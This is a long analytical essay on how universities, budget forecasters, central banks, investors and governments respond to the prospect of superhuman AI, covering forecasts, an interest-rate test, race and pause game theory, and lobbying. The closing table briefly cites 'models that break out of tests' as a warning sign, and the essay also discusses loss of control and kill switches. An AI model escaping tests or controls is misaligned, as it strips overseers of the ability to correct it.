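Other academics object to adapting at all. *The University's Soul Has Been Uploaded*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that universities treat AI as inevitable and make only its opponents explain themselves, when the burden of proof should fall on those who want to bring it into the classroom. In the article's view, students come to university to learn to read closely, make arguments and correct their own errors, so a tool that does these things for them can improve their essays without teaching them those skills.

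The article acknowledges that a meta-analysis of 35 studies found moderate learning gains from AI, and that a review of 67 studies found better results when teachers carefully structured its use. It argues, however, that neither shows lasting, independent learning. It also objects to how universities decide to adopt AI. California State University signed a $16.9 million agreement with OpenAI in 2025. A student leader said nobody had consulted her association, while officials pointed to an advisory committee that included students and staff. The article asks for a right to refuse AI without academic penalty.

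It is unclear how many students share this view. *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much*, an analysis from the University of Kansas, says that 55% of students in the United States and Canada would support a ban on AI at their institution. But the Council had asked students whether a ban would disappoint them, and 55% said it would not. A student who is indifferent to AI could give that answer without wanting a ban.

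Michael Brenner, a Harvard physicist who also works with Google, defends universities in Harvard Gazette's *‘I don’t know if this is going to turn out well.’* (2026). He says that machines can have opinions but cannot be "arbiters of truth", and that the world needs more graduate students. He spent five days checking OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics is a difficult example for his argument, because software can verify a formal proof more reliably than any person, though people still need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

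Teachers who refuse AI may have a better answer to superhuman AI than those who teach students to write prompts. A person who learns to write in order to think clearly still benefits if a machine writes better, just as a runner still benefits from running though cars are faster. But students, parents and governments pay for much of higher education because graduates earn more. If the extra earnings disappeared, a university that offered learning for its own sake would have to find people willing to pay for it or persuade a government to do so.

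### Degrees, enrolment and budgets

Washington University in St Louis plans to hire more than 30 academics over three years to work on AI, in addition to the more than 300 who already do, according to its *AI faculty search underway* (2026). One of the four research areas covers the governance of AI agents and their effects on society and institutions, which would be valuable if such agents surpassed people.

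But the provost justified the plan by saying that AI was changing the nature of work, which existing products are already doing. New academics who get tenure could stay into the 2050s, so the plan also assumes that universities will still need professors then.

A university that expected AGI within a few years might decline to take out a thirty-year loan for a new hall of residence, shorten its professional degrees, or save money for a collapse in applications to study accounting. American universities already have other reasons to do such things. More than 150 colleges have closed or merged since 2016, according to KU, and Boyd expects many more closures as the number of young people falls. Cuts in enrolment plans are therefore poor evidence that trustees expect AGI, unless the trustees give that as their reason.

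## Budget offices, central banks and financial markets

Government forecasters have less room to be vague about AI than a university, which can cut its enrolment plans without saying what it expects from the technology. To work out when a pension fund will run out of money, forecasters have to write down how fast the economy will grow and how many people will have jobs, sometimes for every year until 2100. If they expected superhuman AI within a decade, they would have to change those numbers, regardless of what their directors said in speeches.

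A central forecast is imperfect evidence of what an institution believes. Forecasters who saw a one-in-ten chance of upheaval could reasonably leave it out of their main projection. They would then have good reason to publish a separate scenario, which takes little effort. The scenarios therefore matter as much as the forecast.

### What the official forecasts assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress economic and budget projections. In its *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the economy grows by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, and unemployment falls to 4.2% in 2032. According to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the decade in CBO's forecast, and the agency has published no figure for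 later years. Fortune (2026) reported that output would be 1% higher by 2036 than without AI.

The figure is probably so small because CBO was estimating how existing products would spread through the economy. Its report, as quoted by Quartz, attributes the gain to "the generative AI applications currently in production". CBO could have made much the same forecast if it had expected AI to improve no further.

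The White House is more optimistic. It assumes 3% annual growth, partly because of AI, and projects that the deficit will halve over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). Even that growth rate would only match an ordinary good decade in the late twentieth century.

The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) contains projections to 2100 by the trustees of Social Security, the American public pension system. They expect economic growth to average 1.8% a year until 2035 and 1.7% afterwards, with unemployment at 4.5%. In their most favourable scenario, long-run growth is 2.5%. They also expect workers' share of national income to rise from 58% in 2025 to about 61% in 2035 and stay there for the rest of the century. The share rises even in their pessimistic scenario. If AI took over most paid work, it would probably fall. This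 matters to Social Security because most of its money comes from a tax on wages.

In *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), the Social Security Administration's actuaries describe an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions. They found no consensus on the size or duration of its effect, so they kept their assumption, based on long historical trends, that productivity will grow 1.63% a year. Productivity grew only 1.20% a year between 2007 and 2019, and the actuaries suggest that AI may simply help bring growth back up to its long-run average.

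That method is sensible for a technology like the computer, whose effects are already part of the average. It works less well for machines that could do research themselves, because no earlier period had any. But two private forecasters, S&P Global and Moody's Analytics, expected business productivity to grow by 2.0% and 2.1% a year from the mid-2030s to the mid-2050s, close to the trustees' 2.0%. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, criticizes the trustees from the other direction, finding their productivity assumption unpersuasive because it hides how bad the system's finances are.

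In July 2026, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the British government's independent forecaster, published a 50-year projection in *Fiscal risks and sustainability*. The report assumes growth of about 1.5% a year. Its central estimate is that AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and the most optimistic estimate it cites is 0.8 points.

| | CBO | Social Security Trustees | Office for Budget Responsibility |
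|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 1.8% (2027–2036) | 1.8% to 2035, then 1.7% | About 1.5% over 50 years |
| Work | Unemployment of 4.2% in 2032 | Unemployment of 4.5% from 2028 | Wages stay at 40% of GDP |
| Yearly boost from AI | 0.1 points for a decade | No separate figure | 0.2 points for a decade |
| Scenario of very rapid AI progress | No | No | No, but one in which wages' share of GDP halves |

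All three forecasters finished their work before the Hugging Face breach, and the two American ones relied mainly on data from 2025. Their next editions will better show whether the events of 2026 changed their views.

### Scenarios with more AI in them

The OBR comes closest to examining a world in which machines do much of the work. In one illustrative scenario, AI reduces wages from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075, and profits' share rises by the same amount. Taxes take an average of 46% of wages but only 27% of profits, so the shift costs the government nearly 4% of GDP a year, about as much as Britain spends on education.

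This calculation is useful and resembles the one a finance ministry would need to deliberate about AI. But it spreads the change over 45 years, keeps total output the same as in the main forecast, and leaves out extra spending on people who have lost their jobs. The heads of AI companies expect much faster growth and job displacement, and the OBR has not estimated how the two together would affect the budget.

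CBO also publishes alternative scenarios, and the four in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to the deficit over ten years. The total deficit for the period is $24.4 trillion, so the largest would change it by less than 2%. An economy transformed by AI would surely raise or lower the deficit by more than that.

Dynan and colleagues go further than any of the official forecasters. In their most extreme scenario, productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year for 30 years, 6% of workers (roughly ten million people at present levels of employment) are permanently displaced, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. The economists do not say how likely this is. Douglas Elmendorf, one of the three and the director of CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center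 Square in July that there was no sign of Congress grappling with what AI would do to taxes and spending.

Only a company's forecast includes a scenario that matches the AI companies' own warnings. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Anthropic Institute, model the economy to 2030. In their modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. In the extreme case, it does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year. At that rate the economy doubles in five years, compared with 39 years at CBO's 1.8%. Anthropic has an obvious interest in people believing that its products will be this powerful, but its model also produces a modest case close to the official forecasts.

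### Central banks and the IMF

In June 2025 Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, published a chart of American GDP per person up to 2050. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, one line rises sharply as AI ends scarcity, and another, labelled "extinction", falls to zero. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, remarked that central banks rarely model the economic effects of human extinction.

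Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either extreme much weight. In their Dallas Fed article, they favored a path on which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, leaving GDP per person a few thousand dollars higher in 2050. The chart led to no publicly known change in interest-rate policy, bank supervision or emergency planning. Policymakers would have found it hard to base such a change on the chart, since Wynne and Derr gave no probabilities for the extreme lines.

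The Federal Reserve could adapt its annual stress test, which makes large banks show that they could survive a severe recession. In recent tests, unemployment in the hypothetical recession has risen to about 10%. The Fed could add a case in which well-paid office workers, whom banks usually treat as their safest borrowers, lose their jobs for good and stop paying their mortgages.

Other parts of the Federal Reserve have taken up the subject. The San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025) is the transcript of a talk with the Stanford economist about AI and growth, which the bank arranged through a research network on new technology. Staff in Washington have concentrated on what has already happened. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on jobs and productivity were small so far, although spending on data centres had risen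 sharply.

Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, has warned that the central bank might not be able to counter job losses from AI, according to the economics blog MishTalk. In a normal recession, the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates so that people spend more and companies hire again. If companies could meet the extra demand with software, lower rates would bring back fewer jobs. Responding to the job losses would then fall to Congress, which controls taxes and benefits.

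The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and advises them on economic policy, discussed the prospect of AGI earlier than most institutions. In December 2023 its magazine, *Finance & Development*, published three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek. In the first, AI affects the economy much as earlier technologies did. In the other two, AGI arrives within twenty years or within five, output grows much faster, and wages eventually collapse because machines can do whatever workers do. In June 2024 IMF staff published non-binding advice that governments should prepare for highly disruptive outcomes as well as ordinary ones. They recommended stronger unemployment insurance and better taxation of income from capital, and opposed a special tax on AI.

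### The interest-rate test

Investors make long-range forecasts too, and they lose money when they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have therefore proposed using real interest rates (rates after inflation) to gauge investors' expectations of superhuman AI. They first proposed this in an online essay in January 2023 and developed the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

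People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years or think humanity may not survive that long. Those who expect to be richer may also want to borrow against their future income. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Investors who took superhuman AI seriously would therefore push rates up, whether they expected it to go very well or very badly.

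In a simple version of the model:

real interest rate = impatience + (preference parameter × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it in a year. The preference parameter measures how much they dislike being poor at one time and rich at another. With impatience of 1% and a parameter of 1, the model gives these rates:

| What investors expect | Calculation | Real rate |
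|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% | 1 + (1 × 2) | 3% |
| Growth of 10% | 1 + (1 × 10) | 11% |
| Growth of 10% and a 1% yearly risk of extinction | 1 + (1 × 10) + 1 | 12% |
| Growth of 2% and a 1% yearly risk of extinction | 1 + (1 × 2) + 1 | 4% |

Expected fast growth affects interest rates much more than a modest risk of extinction does, even if the growth is years away. If investors expected ten years of ordinary growth followed by twenty years of 10% growth, a thirty-year bond would have to pay an average of about 8.3% a year.

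Actual rates are nowhere near that. The Washington Examiner put the real rate on US government debt at about 2.2% in May 2026. In the first three months of the year, British government bonds maturing between 2040 and 2065 paid about 2%, according to the OBR. Rates have risen since the 2010s. The Social Security trustees calculate that new bonds for their funds paid an average real rate of 0.8% between 2007 and 2019, but 5.1% between 1979 and 1990, when hardly any investors were thinking about superintelligence.

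These figures are strong evidence that, at least until the spring, most investors did not confidently expect explosive growth. They are much less informative about whether investors saw a small chance of it. If investors saw a 5% chance of 10% growth and otherwise expected 2%, expected growth would be 2.4%, and the model's rate would rise only from 3% to 3.4%. Nobody could distinguish a change that small from the effects of everything else that moves bond prices.

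Looking at the days around major AI releases helps with this problem, because other influences have less time to change. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied releases from 2023 and 2024 in this way. On average, long-term rates fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. One would expect them to rise if the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth was closer. In the simple model, a fall means that investors expected less growth than before or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Some people may also have saved more because they feared for their jobs, which the simple model leaves out.

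### Why low rates might mislead

Investors who expect superhuman AI may act on that belief by buying shares instead of selling bonds. Shares in a company that owns the machines would pay off in a boom, and AI companies' valuations are very high. In a discussion of AI investment with The Capitol Forum, the finance economist Jessica Wachter described a model in which a large AI boom has a 50% chance of happening in each of two years. Wachter calls booms in both years "the singularity", which has a one in four chance if the two years are independent.

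But share prices would also be high if investors expected a few companies to make a great deal of money in an otherwise normal economy. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang found in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023) that after ChatGPT's release, shares in companies whose workers did tasks it could help with rose faster than others. This shows which companies investors expected to benefit, but little about how fast they expected the whole economy to grow.

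Another objection is that investors who believe in superhuman AI may be unable to profit from that belief. If they bet against bonds and humanity dies out, they can't collect. If economic growth accelerates sharply, they collect when they are already rich and need the money least. They might also run out of cash while waiting for others to agree with them.

The bet can pay off well before AI transforms anything, which weakens this objection. If other investors came to share this belief and the real rate rose from 2% to 8.3%, a bond with a single inflation-adjusted payment due in thirty years would immediately lose about five-sixths of its value. A fund that had bet against the bond could take its profit that day. Households can act on the belief without any financial skill, by saving less or taking out a larger mortgage. Still, few professional investors can afford to be ten years early,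 so a minority who are right may not move the price much.

Government borrowing makes the test harder to interpret. CBO expects interest rates to stay above the past decade's average because the federal debt is larger and productivity is growing faster. An investor who sees rates rise can't easily tell how much of the increase comes from each. Dynan and colleagues add that an AI boom might attract foreign money, which would hold American rates down, or require so much investment in computers and power stations that it pushed them up.

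I think the model's most serious weakness is its assumption that everyone shares in the growth. In February 2026 a fictional account of an AI-driven economic crisis captured Wall Street's attention, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). In the passage that MishTalk reproduces, output and profits boom while companies lay off people whom AI has made obsolete. A worker who expected that future would save as much as possible. If most of the gains went to people who were already rich and saved much of their income, rates could stay low even while growth soared. Low rates are therefore better evidence against a widely shared boom than against superhuman AI itself.

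### Plans for mass unemployment

Governments have mostly responded to the threat AI poses to jobs by collecting information and offering training, even though voters worry more about losing jobs to AI than about losing control of it. In his AI Action Plan, Trump asked the Labor Department to set up a research hub to study AI's effect on work and prepare scenarios for different levels of disruption. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed making large employers report layoffs caused by AI. Britain created a unit on AI and the future of work in January 2026 and aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. China's planning agency promised in November to improve early warning of job losses from AI.

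Better information would help governments respond to mass layoffs sooner. But no large country is publicly known to have adopted a plan for that response that specifies the unemployment rate at which new payments would begin, who would receive them and which taxes would fund them. A government could pass such a plan into law now, even if it doesn't expect AGI, and set the trigger high enough that the plan would take effect only if the forecasts of 1.8% growth and 4% unemployment turned out to be badly wrong.

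Without a new programme, people who lose their jobs to AI would depend on those designed for ordinary recessions. In most American states, unemployment benefit lasts at most 26 weeks, on the assumption that a person who loses one job will find another. Congress can extend it quickly, as it did in March 2020 during the pandemic. But it added a flat $600 a week for every recipient, largely because many states' computer systems were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. Replacing most of a laid-off accountant's salary for several years would require systems that can do that calculation, and a source of money other than payroll taxes, which employers stop paying for the accountant once they use software instead.

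## Incentives, competition and slow procedures

A government with no plan for mass unemployment may doubt that it will need one. But institutions can also believe a warning and not act on it, because a rival might gain from their caution, their donors might object, their procedures may be too slow, or the public may lose interest before they finish. These explanations predict different patterns of inaction, so the cases can help to distinguish between them.

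### The race with China as a game

When reporters asked Trump in September whether the AI industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). Amodei had called for a slowdown hours earlier, but he accepts part of this argument. His condition is that the United States slow down only as far as it can without letting China catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

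A simple game shows why the argument is powerful. Suppose two equally advanced countries can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Getting there first is worth 100 points, and coming second is worth nothing. If both pause, they proceed carefully and each has an even chance of being first. If either races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both and leaves no winner. A country that races alone comes first unless the catastrophe happens. The table gives one country's average result, depending on how bad the catastrophe would be.

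| What happens | If catastrophe costs 100 points | If catastrophe costs 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 50 | 50 |
| This country races alone | 60 | 0 |
| Both countries race | 20 | −40 |
| This country pauses alone | −20 | −80 |

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, assuming that governments care more about their strength relative to a rival than about safety. If a catastrophe is scored as a loss of 100 points, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both paused.

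If a catastrophe loses a country 400 points, the country should still race when its rival races, but pause when its rival pauses. This is called a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it is a better model of a race to superintelligence. Two countries in a trust dilemma can keep to a pause without enforcement if each believes the other will.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. With the numbers above, the game changes when the harm from a catastrophe passes 150 points. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates such thresholds in a fuller model where racing carries a 15% risk. It finds that nearly equal countries are the most tempted to race, and that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage over the loser.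 In some cases the leader would pause and the country behind would race to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see the danger as greater, and cite open letters, polls and official actions. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The beliefs of the two governments matter most, and Trump called the danger a hoax four months after the paper appeared.

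People can also drift into a dangerous race through a series of choices that each look sensible. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option earn 68 points each if nothing goes wrong, while two who always choose the safe one earn 59. Once the accumulated risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%, the safe pair does better on average, but the unsafe option still earns more points in each round. Similarly, a company that considers one release at a time may think each new model is worth releasing.

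If competition explained most of the inaction, governments would refuse to slow their own companies, try to hold back their rivals, and accept safety measures that don't slow development. Much of this has happened. The White House Accord sets no limit on capabilities, and both the United States and China have turned to export controls.

Chip sales to China are harder to explain by a fear of being overtaken. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the US administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Supporters of such sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Even so, a government that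 feared being overtaken above all else would probably have hesitated to approve so many chips.

Competition also can't explain why institutions have neglected preparations that wouldn't slow anyone down. China would gain nothing if Britain wrote an emergency scenario for losing control of AI, or if the Congressional Budget Office published a projection with very rapid growth.

### How a verified agreement would change the payoffs

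Inspections could make a pause worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the agreement is worth 50 points. A country that cheats gets 60 if it races alone, but only 20 if its rival finds out in time to start racing again. In this example, inspections would deter cheating if they had more than a one-in-four chance of catching it in time.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, has proposed such an agreement between the major powers. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040 and have AI companies be open about everything except their models' weights. The United States and China would reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 once AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models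 only in audited clusters of computers.

The difficulty with a pause is catching a cheat in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a country that starts six months behind the leader but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. It would take that long because the country at first gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project would need less time the longer the pause lasted. After two years, the country behind could catch up in under six months.

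Closer monitoring can make up for a shorter warning, but eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. All three periods are shorter than the 60-month pause the AI Futures Project wants.

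Gan's figures are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model also assumes that computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that also limited new chips might last much longer. The 2029 date may be a bigger problem, because Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, said in November that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

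China would also have to want the deal. Amodei's plan keeps restrictions on China's access to advanced technology, and the Chinese foreign ministry rejected attempts to curb the country's development, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* reports. A country in second place has less reason to agree to a pause if the terms would keep it there. Trump and Xi have since discussed "joint guardrails", but neither government has published an inspection scheme.

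### Political spending in the midterms

Two networks of political committees together spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterms, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit related to Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections.

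Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it thought it could do more to shape candidates' views on AI policy, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

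The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. But Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain the result. The victory hurt Leading the Future, as Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

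Leading the Future's other spending had mixed results. In South Carolina, it spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in a heavily Republican state. In Florida, it spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Pro-AI spending may matter more in Congress than at the polls. A bill needs the support of both chambers and the president, so its opponents have to stop it at only one stage, and 41 senators are usually enough to do that. Donors can therefore get much of what they want through access to fairly few lawmakers. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, thinks members will now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. Their votes on the federal bills in 2027 will test this better than the election did.

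Campaign spending can't be the original cause of inaction in Congress. Leading the Future, a large AI election fund, started in August 2025, almost two years after Schumer's forums began, and the forums had failed to produce a safety law by then. Companies had lobbied lawmakers long before the fund started, but the forums' failure at least shows that Congress could stall without such a fund. The explanation also doesn't apply to the Vatican or the budget offices, which don't run for election.

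### Dependence on AI investment

Governments may also hesitate because so much wealth now depends on AI. Trump sees the industry as an engine of the stock market, according to AP. In November, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in value within days of Huang's resignation over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. Trump and Vance pressed the board to take Huang back, and it did eleven days after he resigned. Trump may also have had personal reasons, since he is close to Huang, but a president who helps one AI company in this way will probably be reluctant to sign a law that could lower the value of them all.

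The companies have a similar problem, because investors give each of them a reason not to move first. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when they endorsed a slowdown, and Business Day notes that each new capability can help justify further investment. Their leaders still called for a slowdown publicly, but they made most of it depend on what others did. A common rule would reduce the pressure from investors because it would apply to each company's rivals too.

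### The Collingridge dilemma

Institutions also have trouble choosing when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to many inventions. While a technology is new, people can change its course cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to decide how. By the time they understand the effects, so many people depend on the technology that changing its course is difficult and expensive. Few people in 1900 could have predicted what cars would do to cities, and by 1960 many cities had been rebuilt around them.

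Amodei objected to the 2023 pause on the grounds that models were still too weak to study, which is the first half of the dilemma. By 2026 researchers had better evidence, but people had also come to rely on the technology. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

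Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that would let them correct mistakes cheaply, since they would never predict all the effects. For AI, this might mean keeping the ability to shut a system down and not letting a hospital or an army depend on a single model. The advice works less well for loss of control, because Collingridge was mostly concerned with late corrections that are expensive, and people who had lost control of a superintelligent system might not be able to correct anything.

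The dilemma implies that institutions will wait for visible harm, and the federal government indeed began testing models seriously only once they could carry out major cyberattacks. Towns acted earlier on data centres, often before anyone had built one. They could do so because residents already knew roughly how a data centre would affect their electricity and water supply.

### Slow laws and fast models

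The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers had to add duties for general-purpose models halfway through the process, and the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

In the United States, elections shorten the time available to pass AI legislation. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in mid-September that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch controlled by the companies. That procedure is fast, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. Disputes between committees over which of them should handle AI add to the delay.

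METR's measurements indicate how much AI could change in the meantime. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the term "time horizon" for the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that this horizon had reached 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

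The SAFE AI Act would allow 18 months before most of its measures began. If the trend continued for that long, the horizon would double five times:

27 hours × 2⁵ = 864 hours

That is more than five months of full-time work. The calculation is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes without argument that the trend continues. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead, it would reach about 160 hours.

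The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the result anywhere between about 380 and 2,000 hours. At METR's rate of growth, it would shift when models reached a given horizon by just over four months.

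Ordinary work is messier than METR's tests. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. This suggests a horizon of a few hours inside the company, far below 27 hours. In tests of judgement, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing.

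But OpenAI's agents are improving quickly too. In March they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long. At that pace, the length of task they can handle would grow about sixfold in 18 months. If legislators wrote detailed rules for today's models, the rules would go out of date by either measure, though letting a regulator revise the details would avoid part of the problem.

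Slow procedures explain much of the response by Congress and the EU, but less of the response by institutions that can act alone. American officials put export controls on two Anthropic models without a new law, and theoretical computer scientists changed the rules of a leading conference for its next edition. The pope can mention superintelligence without a vote. Even Congress can move fast in an emergency. In March 2020, it passed about $2 trillion in pandemic relief within weeks, after people had begun dying and businesses had closed.

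### How long attention lasts

Legislators rarely work that fast unless the public is paying attention. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
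4. Interest declines as people grow discouraged or bored, or feel threatened by the solution.
5. The issue gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes created earlier often survive.

Experts had worried about superhuman AI for decades before 2026, which fits Downs's first stage. The Hugging Face breach, Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown resemble the second stage, except that confidence was low, since many Americans doubted that the government had a plan. Few people had yet faced the drawbacks of a slowdown. If share prices fell or China announced a better model, support for a slowdown might weaken, as Downs would predict.

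Several months is too short a time to test a theory about a whole cycle. AI also differs from the issues Downs had in mind, because companies keep releasing new models and each serious incident could revive public interest. Campaigners are also trying to sustain that interest. AP reports that in early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development.

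The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that major policy changes usually need three things at the same time: a problem that officials recognise, a workable proposal, and favourable politics. These develop largely independently. When they coincide, a "policy window" opens, and people who have prepared a proposal have to push it through before the window closes.

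In Washington, concern about AI, legislative proposals and favourable political conditions did not coincide in the autumn. Concern was strongest in September, when Congress was about to leave for the campaign and the president was dismissing the danger. That month, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major AI safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Sanders's proposed ban and the FRONTIER Act already existed, but SAFE and MONITOR did not appear until after the election. METR published its report on faster AI progress at Anthropic on 5 November, two days after the vote, when most political reporters were busy with the results.

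Congress will be more favourable from January, but Trump can still veto its bills. Lawmakers also have other AI issues to pursue. Many Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia and its chip sales, which could take up hearings that might otherwise deal with loss of control.

California fits Kingdon's account better because its legislature had auditor bills ready for the governor to sign in September. The White House Accord also came within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, but it was easier to agree on because it had no legal force.

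### Ozone and pandemics

Governments have sometimes acted on a scientific warning before the worst harm arrived. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed the warning. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In 1987, before scientists had fully settled what caused the hole, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by half.

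The Montreal Protocol dealt with several obstacles that now affect AI. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support limits and could expect to sell substitutes. Members restricted CFC trade with non-members, which made joining more attractive. They also reviewed the targets regularly, so the first version did not have to be right, and by 1990 they had agreed on a full phase-out. Nearly every country now takes part. Gan cites the protocol as an agreement whose terms the parties could check.

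Pandemics show how preparation can fail even when officials accept a warning. Britain ranked pandemic influenza among its most serious risks and rehearsed for one in 2016. The exercise showed that the country could not cope with a severe outbreak, but the government had not carried out many of the resulting recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. The United States used much of its stock of protective masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index rated these two countries the best prepared in the world. Both later had higher COVID-19 death rates than many countries ranked below them.

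| | Ozone depletion | Pandemics before 2020 | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | A measured hole over Antarctica | Earlier outbreaks, such as SARS in 2003 | Models that break out of tests, and faster AI research |
| Who had to act | A few chemical producers and their governments at first | Almost every government and health service | A few companies and governments to slow AI down, but many more institutions to prepare for its effects |
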